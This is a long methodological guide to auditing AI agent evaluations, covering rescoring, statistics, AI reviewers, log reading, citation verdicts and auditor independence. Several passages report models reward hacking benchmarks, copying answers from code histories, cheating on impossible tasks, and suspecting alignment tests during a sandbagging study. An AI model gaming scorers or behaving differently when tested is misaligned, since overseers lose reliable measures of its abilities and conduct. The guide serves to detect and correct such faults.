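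These results show what an agent could do, and BenchJack had an advantage over most agents because it studied the scoring code in advance. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real runs used such shortcuts by applying a method called HackDetect to 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. HackDetect uses a judge model to look first for a shortcut that the test exposed, then for signs that the agent used it, and finally for credit for the result. The judge has to cite specific records for each, and software checks that those records exist.

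Shao and colleagues report exposures and reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. The first figure is a share of runs and the second a share of tasks, and each covers only one of the 15 benchmarks. Neither shows that agents broke into anything in two-thirds of cases. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to construct an efficient sorting procedure and submitted the best one known, which is publicly documented. HackDetect counts the full marks as misleading because the agent did no search of its own. That is reasonable if the task was meant to test discovery, but many readers would say that the agent knew the answer.

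NIST also describes cases from other evaluators. Agents on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of the code in a project's history. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. An auditor can use this method by adding a few impossible tasks to a test, although after July 2026 it would be unwise to do so before checking that the test environment is sealed.

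### Rescoring a result after finding a fault

HackDetect's three steps are also a good way to begin rescoring, because a fault that no agent used may not have changed any score. The score can stand if an agent opened a hidden answer file but didn't use it in its submission, and it isn't inflated if the agent copied the answers but got no credit for them. But a scorer that gives marks to an empty submission inflates the score even if the agent did nothing wrong.

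For runs in which a shortcut did earn credit, Shao and colleagues subtract the score the agent would have got without it:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

The second score can come from re-running the same task with the shortcut removed, or from a defensible baseline. Across the paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. Without a comparison score, an auditor can show that the fault mattered but not how much.

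An auditor can still estimate the most that copying could have added to a score. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories, so copying could account for up to about 20 percentage points of that score.

| Treatment of the copied answers | Score |
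|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 81% |
| Leave those tasks out | 77% |
| Count them as failures | 61% |

The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so its honest score is at least 61%. If we leave the tasks out, we assume that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is probably generous if it copied mostly when it was stuck. If it solved 40% of them in a re-run without the histories, G would be 0.6 on the affected tasks, the overall inflation would be about 12 points (0.6 × 20), and the corrected score would be about 69%.

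Excluding runs is safer when the fault came before the agent had done anything. For example, an earlier run caused the fault in the ten hospital runs that started without an audit folder, so dropping them doesn't favour any kind of behaviour. It raises the rate of missing records from 24% to 27% (24 in 90). But dropping runs in which the agent chose a shortcut biases the result, just as dropping crashed runs can. The auditor should include such runs in the total as failures, or as a range, when testing ability, and report the breach as a separate result when testing conduct.

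If the agent could alter the scorer or the log, the old records may be wrong, so the evaluators have to repair the environment and run the test again rather than rescore the records. They should include some tasks that the fault didn't affect, to check whether the repair also removed legitimate help. NIST reports that when the company Scale AI blocked its agents from Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers were available, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that fall may have come from losing material that the agents were entitled to use.

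A comparison between models needs the same correction for every model. As NIST points out, a loophole effectively penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. Correcting only the model caught using the loophole would leave any other model that used it with an unfair advantage.

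## Testing the audit by re-running, reading logs and using AI reviewers

An auditor who reads all the code may still miss a fault, or find one that never affected a run. The best evidence on how much checking is needed comes from economics and political science, where large teams have re-examined published studies.

### Coding errors in published research

In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024) and hundreds of co-authors rechecked 110 papers from leading journals. According to the published version (Brodeur, 2026), 79 of the papers were in economics and 31 in political science, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. IZA, the institute that issued the working paper, says small teams of researchers, from PhD students to professors, re-ran each study's code, looked for errors in it and tried other ways of analysing the data.

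More than 85% of the studies reproduced fully. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of all the studies, not counting small problems such as missing software packages. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a tenth of the studies must have reproduced fully despite containing an error. This can happen because a bug gives the same wrong answer every time the code runs, so a successful re-run shows only that the shared code produces the published number.

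Across 5,511 re-analyses, about 70% of results held up. The teams were also varying legitimate analytic choices, so the other 30% does not measure how often coding errors overturned a result. Errors and choices can be hard to separate even in a single study. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a famous estimate of how legal abortion affected crime, which shrank after two economists found both coding errors and questionable choices in the analysis.

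More experienced teams found lower robustness, perhaps because they were better at spotting weaknesses or tried harsher tests. Either way, a clean result from a beginner is weaker evidence than one from an expert.

People's expectations also affect which errors they find. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) tested whether people are more likely to find a coding error when it produces an unexpected result. It concludes that coding errors may bias research as well as making results noisier. If researchers check surprising results harder, errors that produce the expected answer tend to go unnoticed. An auditor who thinks a model is safe could easily check a finding that it is dangerous harder than a finding that it is safe. One remedy is for somebody to read the code and write down its faults before seeing the results.

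### AI reviewers that compare a paper with its code

AI reviewers are cheap enough to run on every file, but they miss a lot. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers, and added 543 that GPT-5 created by editing code. It then gave 22 models the papers with their code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

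The models were much better at avoiding false alarms. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' findings by hand and added the valid ones to the known discrepancies, for a total of 129.

| Model | Share of its findings that were valid (precision) | Share of the 129 that it found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

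The real recall is probably lower, since the 129 include only discrepancies that some person or model had already noticed.

Models did worst when the code did something important that the paper left out. A reviewer who checks each sentence of a paper against the code can miss these omissions, because no sentence describes them. Hidden assumptions are often omissions like this. Models also did worse with longer inputs, and most did worst on the newest papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training. Both weaknesses matter for safety audits, which usually involve a large harness and new code.

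The benchmark's definition of a discrepancy matters even more, because it excludes much of what a safety auditor is looking for. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs, as well as any default setting that differs from the paper's if a user can set the paper's value in a configuration file or on the command line. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether code implements the scientific method a paper describes, which is their purpose. But if the hospital paper reported a limit of 100 messages and the launch script set 30, the mismatch would probably not count, and neither would a misspelt path in the clean-up rule. The 46.7% therefore doesn't estimate how many such faults an AI reviewer would find.

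*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results with a team of agents. Some extract claims from the paper being checked and look for them in the code, while others pick out notable code and look for it in the paper. The agents then discuss possible misreadings for up to two rounds, and a filter discards differences that seem trivial. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for GPT-5.4 on the 92 real discrepancies.

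| Method | Discrepancies found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Simple two-way team | 69 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude without the filter | 75 | 26 | 81.5% | 74.3% |
| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Only part of the rise from 46.7% to 80.4% comes from the new method. GPT-5.4 alone found 58.7%, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a different model to judge which findings matched.

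On this test, the filter performed very well, removing 21 false alarms and only one real discrepancy. It could still be a bad choice for a safety audit, because it discards code that seems peripheral to a paper's scientific contribution, such as code that sets up the environment. A message limit or a retry rule could easily look peripheral. An auditor would do better to turn the filter off and sort through the extra false alarms.

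Dude also found 45 valid discrepancies in 20 recent conference papers, with 3 false alarms. Nobody knows how many it missed in those papers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues want humans to make the final judgement.

### AI reviewers that check tasks and scorers

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, environment and tests, and had to cite the files behind every finding. It reported major issues, which are supposed to make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. Safety and alignment had the highest rate of the nine subject areas, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks. About half of the issues in that area concerned scoring.

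These rates are based on the AI auditor's judgments, some of which are wrong. When human experts reviewed 56 major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected, or 17 counting partial matches.

On eight benchmarks, the agent did one audit from the task files alone and another with recordings of real runs. On average, the audit without recordings gave a major rating to only 53% of the issues that the other audit rated major. Some of this disagreement may be chance, since two identical audits might also disagree. But the recordings exposed faults that the files could not, such as an environment that had changed since it was built. The files were better for finding ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests, so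 an auditor needs both.

An AI reviewer's finding is easier to trust when it comes with a test that anyone can run. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write new tests for 4,487 pieces of code that had passed their benchmarks. A test counted only if it checked something the task asked for and the benchmark's reference solution passed it. By this standard, 34.4% of the pieces of code should not have passed. A cheaper version audits a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, for about 15% of the cost, but the full audit supported only half of the failures that the cheaper version reported.

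The hospital auditor could write a similar test in a few lines. It would run the general clean-up command on a fresh server and check whether the audit folder survives. The result would be stronger evidence that the rule exists than any description of the code.

### The Agents4Science code audits

Without such tests, readers can't tell how reliable a published AI audit is. Agents4Science was a conference in October 2025 at which AI agents were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 complete submissions and 48 accepted papers. The conference website also has audits of submitted code. They read like reports by a human expert, but an AI agent wrote them, and the website's *Paper Submissions* page labels each one the "result of an agentic audit". The website doesn't name the model. The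 organisers' paper describes their checks for invented references and hidden instructions but not the code audits, so there is no published error rate for them.

Some of the findings are valuable and easy to verify. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 291 found no executable code, although the authors had promised scripts. It also found that the paper reported a score of 97.5% for its method, while the submitted data gave 89.5%. Anyone can confirm the mismatch by opening one file. The audit also suggests that somebody may have inflated the results by hand, but the mismatch is weak evidence of that. It treats the lack of a version history as a warning sign, whereas the audit of submission 213 also found none but assumed that the authors had cleaned up the files for submission.

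Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 213 concerns a neural network that chooses investments in office buildings. The AI auditor noticed that the evaluation code used only the network's last layer and skipped the two before it. It concluded that every evaluation result was based on wrong values. But by its own account, the last layer takes 64 numbers and the code was giving it 14, so the multiplication should stop with an error instead of returning a wrong value. If so, the paper's results can't have come from this line as submitted. The auditor found a real fault but misjudged its effect, which running the line once would have shown. The report also concludes that the bugs "invalidate" the results and that the core research is "likely valid".

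In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on submission 284, the AI auditor lists as a medium-severity issue that language models made up all the experimental results in the papers the code generates. It then acknowledges that the study was designed this way. Anyone who counted the issues in such a report would count a disclosed design choice as a fault.

Asking the authors would resolve many of these cases. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had authors declare in advance which results their code should reproduce. An AI agent investigated, and human reviewers approved each request before it went to the authors. The process raised 20 issues across 36 papers, and further checks supported closing all of them, though some results remained only partly reproduced. Publishing the 20 issues as errors straight away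 would have been unfair to at least some of the authors.

### Repeating the evaluation unchanged

Before changing anything, the auditor should repeat the evaluation as it was. The quickest first step is to rescore the stored trajectories. The result should match exactly unless a model does the judging. On the hospital test, the averaging script should again count 24 deletions in 80 runs. If it doesn't, the auditor has the wrong script or the wrong trajectories.

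New runs of the agent will differ by chance. Records were missing in 24 of the original 100 runs. For a second batch of 100 with the same true rate, the difference between the batches should usually stay within

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Anything from 12 to 36 runs with missing records would therefore count as a successful repeat, which shows how little a repeat of this size can establish.

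A failed repeat doesn't imply misconduct. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* lists the usual causes, including missing code, undocumented settings and changed software versions. An AI evaluation may also fail to repeat because the company has replaced or withdrawn the model. In that case the auditor can still rescore the old trajectories, but new runs would test a different system.

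### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the auditor makes the clean-up rule skip protected folders, raises the message limit from 30 to 100, and finds that the deletion rate hasn't changed. The new rule may have prevented some deletions while the longer runs allowed others. Testing each change separately would show the effect of each, and testing them together would then show whether they interact.

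The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To compare a rate *p*₁ with a rate *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Original rate | Rate after the change | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
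| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 24% | 12% | 160 |
| 24% | 15% | 300 |
| 3% | 1% | 770 |

If fixing the clean-up rule lowered the rate from 24% to 15%, the hospital group's 100 runs would usually be too few to detect the change. An auditor can find the nine affected runs by reading the logs, without new runs. But as with Payne's accidents, a recount can't show what would have happened next. The agent might have then deleted the folder by name, so the rate under the new rule could be higher than 15%.

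An auditor who tests 20 harmless changes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. It helps to write down the planned comparisons before running them, as Gringras did in the scaffolding study, and to require stronger evidence when there are many. Small samples have also misled auditors. For example, a correlation across seven models disappeared when Wang, Han and colleagues tested 18.

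### A worked example of a rare behaviour

Suppose an agent attacks a machine outside its assignment in 3 of 400 runs, a rate of 0.75%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.0075 ± 1.96 × √(0.0075 × 0.9925/400) = −0.1% to 1.6%

A negative rate is impossible, and the formula is unreliable with so few cases. An exact interval contains the true rates that are compatible with three attacks. Its upper end is 2.2%, the rate at which three or fewer attacks would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is 0.15%, the rate at which three or more would be equally rare. The data are compatible with anything from one attack in about 650 runs to one in about 45.

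The auditor then rewrites an ambiguous instruction, does another 400 runs and sees no attacks. This is weak evidence that the ambiguity caused the three attacks in the first batch. If the new wording made no difference, each attack was equally likely to fall in either batch, so the chance that all three would fall in the first is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

If the change had no effect and there were six attacks across two equal batches of runs, the chance that all six came before the change would be one in 64. At an attack rate of 0.75%, the auditor would need about 800 runs of each version to expect six attacks in the first batch. If that costs too much, the auditor can restart recorded runs from just before each attack, with and without the ambiguity. Attacks will usually be much more common from there, so the comparison needs fewer runs. But this measures how often the agent attacks once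 it has reached that point, so it can't replace the 0.75% figure.

### When a reformatted prompt changes the result

Some effects are large enough to see in a few dozen runs. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Both copies received the same role, a strategic player whose goal is to maximise its payoff. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when the role was written as a plain paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when it was written as a descriptive bullet list.

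Each version had 30 runs, and the 95% interval for the 75.2-point drop was 62.0 to 88.3. Ye and colleagues correctly treated each run as one observation. A player's choice in one round depends heavily on earlier rounds, so counting all 600 choices as separate observations would have made the result look far more precise than it was.

The effect of formatting on cooperation depended on both the model and the opponent. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Reformatting GPT-5.2's role changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, about a third of the effect when two copies of the model played each other. An auditor who tested GPT-5.2 only against fixed-rule opponents would have greatly underestimated the effect on the pair. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between two copies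 than against fixed-rule opponents.

An audit can miss a change by measuring the wrong thing. A second simulation, of a social network, compared two versions of GPT-5.2's role, one in bullet points and one rewritten as prose. The two versions agreed on 99.7% of the agents' choices of action, such as replying or reposting, but on only 55.1% of the people the agents replied to or reposted. The network also ended up less divided by opinion with the prose version.

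Ye and colleagues turn these lessons into an audit card with five steps. Researchers

1. state the claim
2. list the choices that could affect it, and mark which ones matter to the claim
3. register the changes they will test, and how they will judge whether a reworded prompt still means the same
4. report how much each change moved the result
5. state how far the claim extends

The card has four possible verdicts. The examples here apply them to the hospital test.

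| Verdict | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Robust | The deletion rate stays about the same under every change tested |
| Scope-limited | Deletions stop when the records officer replies, so the claim holds only for a silent officer |
| Implementation-sensitive | Deletions stop when the role becomes a bullet list, which should make no difference |
| Inconclusive | There are too few runs to tell |

The choice between "scope-limited" and "implementation-sensitive" depends largely on the second step, which is a matter of judgement. Authors who dislike a verdict could decide afterwards that the format of a role was an important condition, so they should register their list first. The third step matters because part of the 75-point drop could come from a change of meaning, not format, if the bullet list gave more emphasis to maximising payoff. The card covers only the simulation, so an evaluation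 with a faulty scorer could still receive a "robust" verdict because the scorer makes the same mistake in every version.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), by the same team, argues that the audit should be as strong as the claim, so a finding need not pass every possible test. A simulation that only suggests an idea needs a check that the result isn't due to one prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs more testing, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the most. By this standard, Payne's nuclear crisis study would need a much stronger audit if it were used to advise governments than if it were used to generate hypotheses.

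### The case for reading logs

Re-running shows that a change affected the result, but often not how. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent evaluation isn't credible unless somebody analyses its logs. The benchmark, the scaffold and the model each produce part of a log, while the score reflects only the final outcome. Two models with the same score may have reached it through skill, a shortcut or a broken task. The comparison by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues supports this, since their AI auditor found many major faults only when it had recordings of runs.

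Redaction and restricted access can keep logs, like code, from leaking a test's answers. But Kirgis and colleagues concede that building an accurate picture of a run isn't trivial, because it may have thousands of steps and several agents working at once. Reading only a sample of the logs, or having an AI read them, reduces that work.

It is harder to decide how far to trust the reasoning that models write. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially important because intentions often appear there before any action. But Anthropic came to regret inferring its models' beliefs from such text after the 2026 break-ins. A sensible compromise is to use the reasoning to find runs worth examining, then use the agent's actions and re-runs to work out why it acted.

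### Choosing which trajectories to read

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends defining the purpose of the analysis first. Questions such as "Can the agent solve a coding challenge?" and "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" require different evidence from the same logs. The paper's example, a quality check on 40 hacking tasks, starts by establishing which tools the agent had and what the agent knew about being tested.

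An auditor should first read every run that the headline result depends on and every run that the score leaves out, unless there are too many to read. In the hospital test, those are the 24 runs with missing records and the 20 dropped runs. The auditor should also read the 12 runs that hit the message limit, because their scores may be wrong.

The auditor then reads a random sample of the remaining runs, spread across all the tasks so that a fault in one task doesn't go unnoticed. By the 3/*n* rule for behaviours that never appear, a sample of 60 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of runs. For a fault that affects 1% of runs, the auditor needs a sample of 300. Any overall rate has to be corrected for the uneven sampling. If the auditor read every harmful run but only a tenth of the harmless ones, each harmless run they read has to count ten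 times.

An AI reader can go through tens of thousands of runs and flag the suspicious ones. People still have to check some of the runs it didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't show how much it missed. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 runs for a particular fault, and reviewers confirm 180 of them. They also read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find 3 with the same fault. That suggests the AI reader missed about 98 cases, so it found roughly 65% of the total (180 out of 278).

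Three faulty runs are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 faulty runs out of 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the AI reader could have found from 39% to 90% of all faulty runs. If the reviewers read 1,200 unflagged runs instead and found 12 faulty ones, the range would narrow to 51–78%.

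## Deciding whether the finding can be cited

An official who wants to quote the 30% figure needs a much shorter answer than the dozen notes about rules, limits and parsers that an audit of the hospital test could easily produce.

### Four verdicts

The four verdicts in this table are a proposal, not an established standard. Each verdict applies to one sentence that somebody wants to cite, so two sentences about the same study can get different verdicts.

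| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Cite as stated | No fault changes the claim's direction, size or scope |
| Cite with named conditions | The direction holds, and the sentence can include the corrected figure or the narrower scope |
| Cite only as a result about this harness | The record of the runs is sound, but nobody has shown that the result holds outside this harness, or it changes greatly there |
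| Do not cite | The faults reverse the claim or leave its direction unknown, or the runs never tested it |

A claim's direction is its basic conclusion, such as that model A is more dangerous than model B, that a rate is below some limit, or that a model does something at all. Its size is how much or how often, and its scope is the models, tasks and settings it covers. The auditor should check direction first, because a more precise percentage doesn't help if the claim may be backwards.

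According to OpenAI, METR's first results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The claim that GPT-5.4 can do several hours of work can still be cited, but only with the lower figure.

Anyone who cites Apollo Research's good result for GPT-5.5 should also mention signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to train skills out of it, then checked whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

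OpenAI's research figure for compromised infrastructure gets the third verdict because the rate can be far lower in the ChatGPT setup. The claim that GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's simulation gets the fourth because the simulation engine, not the model, selected that action.

An audit often finds several faults, and the auditor should correct them together before choosing a verdict. Two faults that each look minor may together reverse a claim, or they may cancel out. If the authors won't provide the files needed to measure a fault's effect, the auditor should work out the largest effect the fault could have had and judge the claim on that.

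### An invented report

Suppose a paper reports that an agent took a harmful action in 6% of runs, because the scorer flagged 12 of 200. The auditor finds that in 4 of the 12, the model chose a harmless action and the rule engine replaced it with the harmful one. Another 40 runs hit a step limit before the agent reached the decision being tested, and the scorer counted them all as safe.

That leaves 8 harmful choices in the 160 runs that reached the decision, or 5%. This is close to the published 6% only because the two corrections partly offset each other. Removing the imposed actions lowers the rate from 12/200 to 8/200, or 4%, and removing the unfinished runs from the total raises it to 8/160.

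The unfinished runs matter more than the small change suggests. The rate over all 200 runs is 4% if none of the unfinished runs would have ended in harm, and 24% (48/200) if all of them would have. The 5% is a good estimate for the whole set only if the unfinished runs would have ended in harm at the same rate as the others, and they may not have. An agent that uses many steps may be looking hard for a safe solution, or it may have run out of safe options and be about to try a harmful one.

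The rate is also uncertain because of chance. The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 in 160 is 2.2% to 9.6%, which doesn't account for the 40 missing outcomes.

The verdict is "cite with named conditions", and the sentence that may now be cited is:

> In a simulated test, the model chose the harmful action in 8 of the 160 runs that reached the decision (5%), but another 40 runs hit a step limit first, so the rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

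A real citation would also name the model version and the scaffold. Other sentences about the same runs get different verdicts:

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes chose the harmful action in this test | Cite as stated | It did so in eight runs |
| The model took the harmful action in 6% of runs | Cite with named conditions | The direction holds, but the figure needs correcting |
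| About 5% of the model's real users should expect the harmful action | Cite only as a result about this harness | Nobody has tested the model in the product |
| The model takes the harmful action in fewer than 10% of runs | Do not cite | The range includes rates on both sides of 10% |

Restarting the 40 unfinished runs from where they stopped, with a higher limit, would probably settle whether the last claim holds. It fails if at least 12 of them end in harm, which may seem unlikely because that is 30%, six times the rate among completed runs. If 2 of them ended in harm, the rate over all 200 runs would be 5%, and if 20 did, it would be 14%.

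### What to check in an hour

A reader with an hour usually has only the paper and whatever files are public. The minimum is to:

1. Write down the exact sentence to be cited, then look for the model version, scaffold, setting and number of runs behind it.
2. Find the two numbers behind each percentage and redo the division.
3. Look for runs that crashed, timed out, refused or gave unreadable output, and calculate the result with them counted each way.
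4. Search the appendices and the code for anything that changes the agent's actions or ends a run early.
5. Read the full prompt for conflicting instructions, and check that the agent had a permitted way to stop.
6. Find out what the scorer examines, then read two harmful trajectories and two harmless ones.
7. Look for corrections, newer versions of the paper and replies from the authors.

In the invented report, the third step would reveal the 40 unfinished runs if the paper or its files included a count. The fourth step might reveal the rule that imposed harmful actions, but not how often it took effect.

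An hour is often enough to reject or narrow a sentence, but seldom enough to justify "cite as stated", because a reader who hasn't seen the logs can't tell whether the published code is the code that ran. A reader who finds nothing wrong can still cite the result by attributing it to its authors and stating its conditions.

### What to check in a week

An auditor with a week, the code and the logs can do most of the work in the earlier sections:

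| Day | Work | What the auditor should have by the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the long version of the claim, request missing files and rescore the stored trajectories | The published number, reproduced from the records, or a reason why it can't be |
| 2 | Read the environment's rules and trace each limit and default to the log; start an unchanged repeat overnight | A recount based on what the model chose |
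| 3 | Rebuild the model's requests; give the scorer an agent that does nothing, one that always gives the same answer, and some hand-written runs | A list of what the model never saw and what the scorer gets wrong |
| 4 | Test the container's connections and credentials; read every flagged or excluded run and a random sample of the rest | A count of the runs that each fault affected |
| 5 | Re-run with the most suspicious component changed, or restart runs from just before the decision | An estimate of the fault's effect, and a draft to send to the authors |

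While reading the logs, the auditor should look for the five distortions on OpenAI's list: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. The auditor should also check whether the tasks measure the property named in the claim. Researchers call this construct validity, and an evaluation can lack it even if its harness has no flaws. Steunebrink (2026) writes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits of widely used agent benchmarks frequently find problems with construct validity and missing statistical tests.

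The fifth day's re-runs will often be too small to detect a modest effect. If so, the auditor should report the range of effects consistent with the data rather than call the fault harmless.

### Who should audit

The people who wrote a harness know it best, but they also have the strongest reasons to believe its results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may catch mistakes, but the company's own model isn't an outside reviewer either, because the assessment is about Claude models.

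In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced in the same post that it had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace.

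Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a long assessment it carried out there in the autumn. METR did accept free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Refusing payment deals with only one kind of dependence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the legal standard for accountants, who would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

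These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less for an audit of one evaluation's code when the evidence is public, because anyone can open the averaging script and see that it drops 20 runs. Independence matters most when readers have to take the auditor's word, as they usually do when a company can withhold evidence.

### The right to publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of a review matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during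 the company's pre-publication review.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because its models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

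The withheld examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of one safeguard but didn't reverse the main conclusion. Under the four verdicts, the claim of low risk could be cited with the conditions that it applied to July's models and rested mainly on what those models couldn't do. Someone who had read only the public version might have relied on the monitoring and kept relying on it as the models improved.

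METR had much deeper access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

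A small difference in wording can matter as much as a redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the same claim by Anthropic. The public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may well have been true, but readers couldn't learn from it how close the estimate was to 2.

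METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Terms to agree before the audit

The auditor and the authors should settle the terms before either side knows the result:

- **Payment.** Any fee is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the verdict. The audit report names whoever paid and lists any free computing.
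- **Access.** The auditor gets the code and complete logs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and lists whatever the authors withheld.
- **Publication.** The authors can ask for redactions to protect secrets or dangerous details, but they can't block the verdict. The auditor can say whether the redacted material affected it.
- **Reply.** The authors see the draft and have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and explain their choices. The auditor publishes their reply with the audit.

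METR's practice offers examples to follow for the last two terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the exchange had changed. If METR had published only the second review, readers could not have told a justified correction from a concession made under pressure.

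The right of reply also protects authors from mistaken auditors. The invented report's authors might explain that the 40 runs stopped because the agent had finished the job and was idling. If the logs confirmed this, those runs really would be safe and the rate would be 8/200, or 4%.

### What current rules require

Official guidance still gives auditors little power to demand evaluation code.

The American draft closest to the subject is NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers automated tests of language models. NIST accepted comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft's voluntary practices include defining what to measure and choosing a benchmark that measures it, which is also where an audit starts. The draft concentrates on what models can do, though NIST notes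 that many of the practices apply to other kinds of behaviour.

International guidance relies partly on that draft. NAAIMES does not cover agentic evaluations, and for questions about scaffolds and sandboxes it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a METR protocol and other documents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding which claims a score supports.

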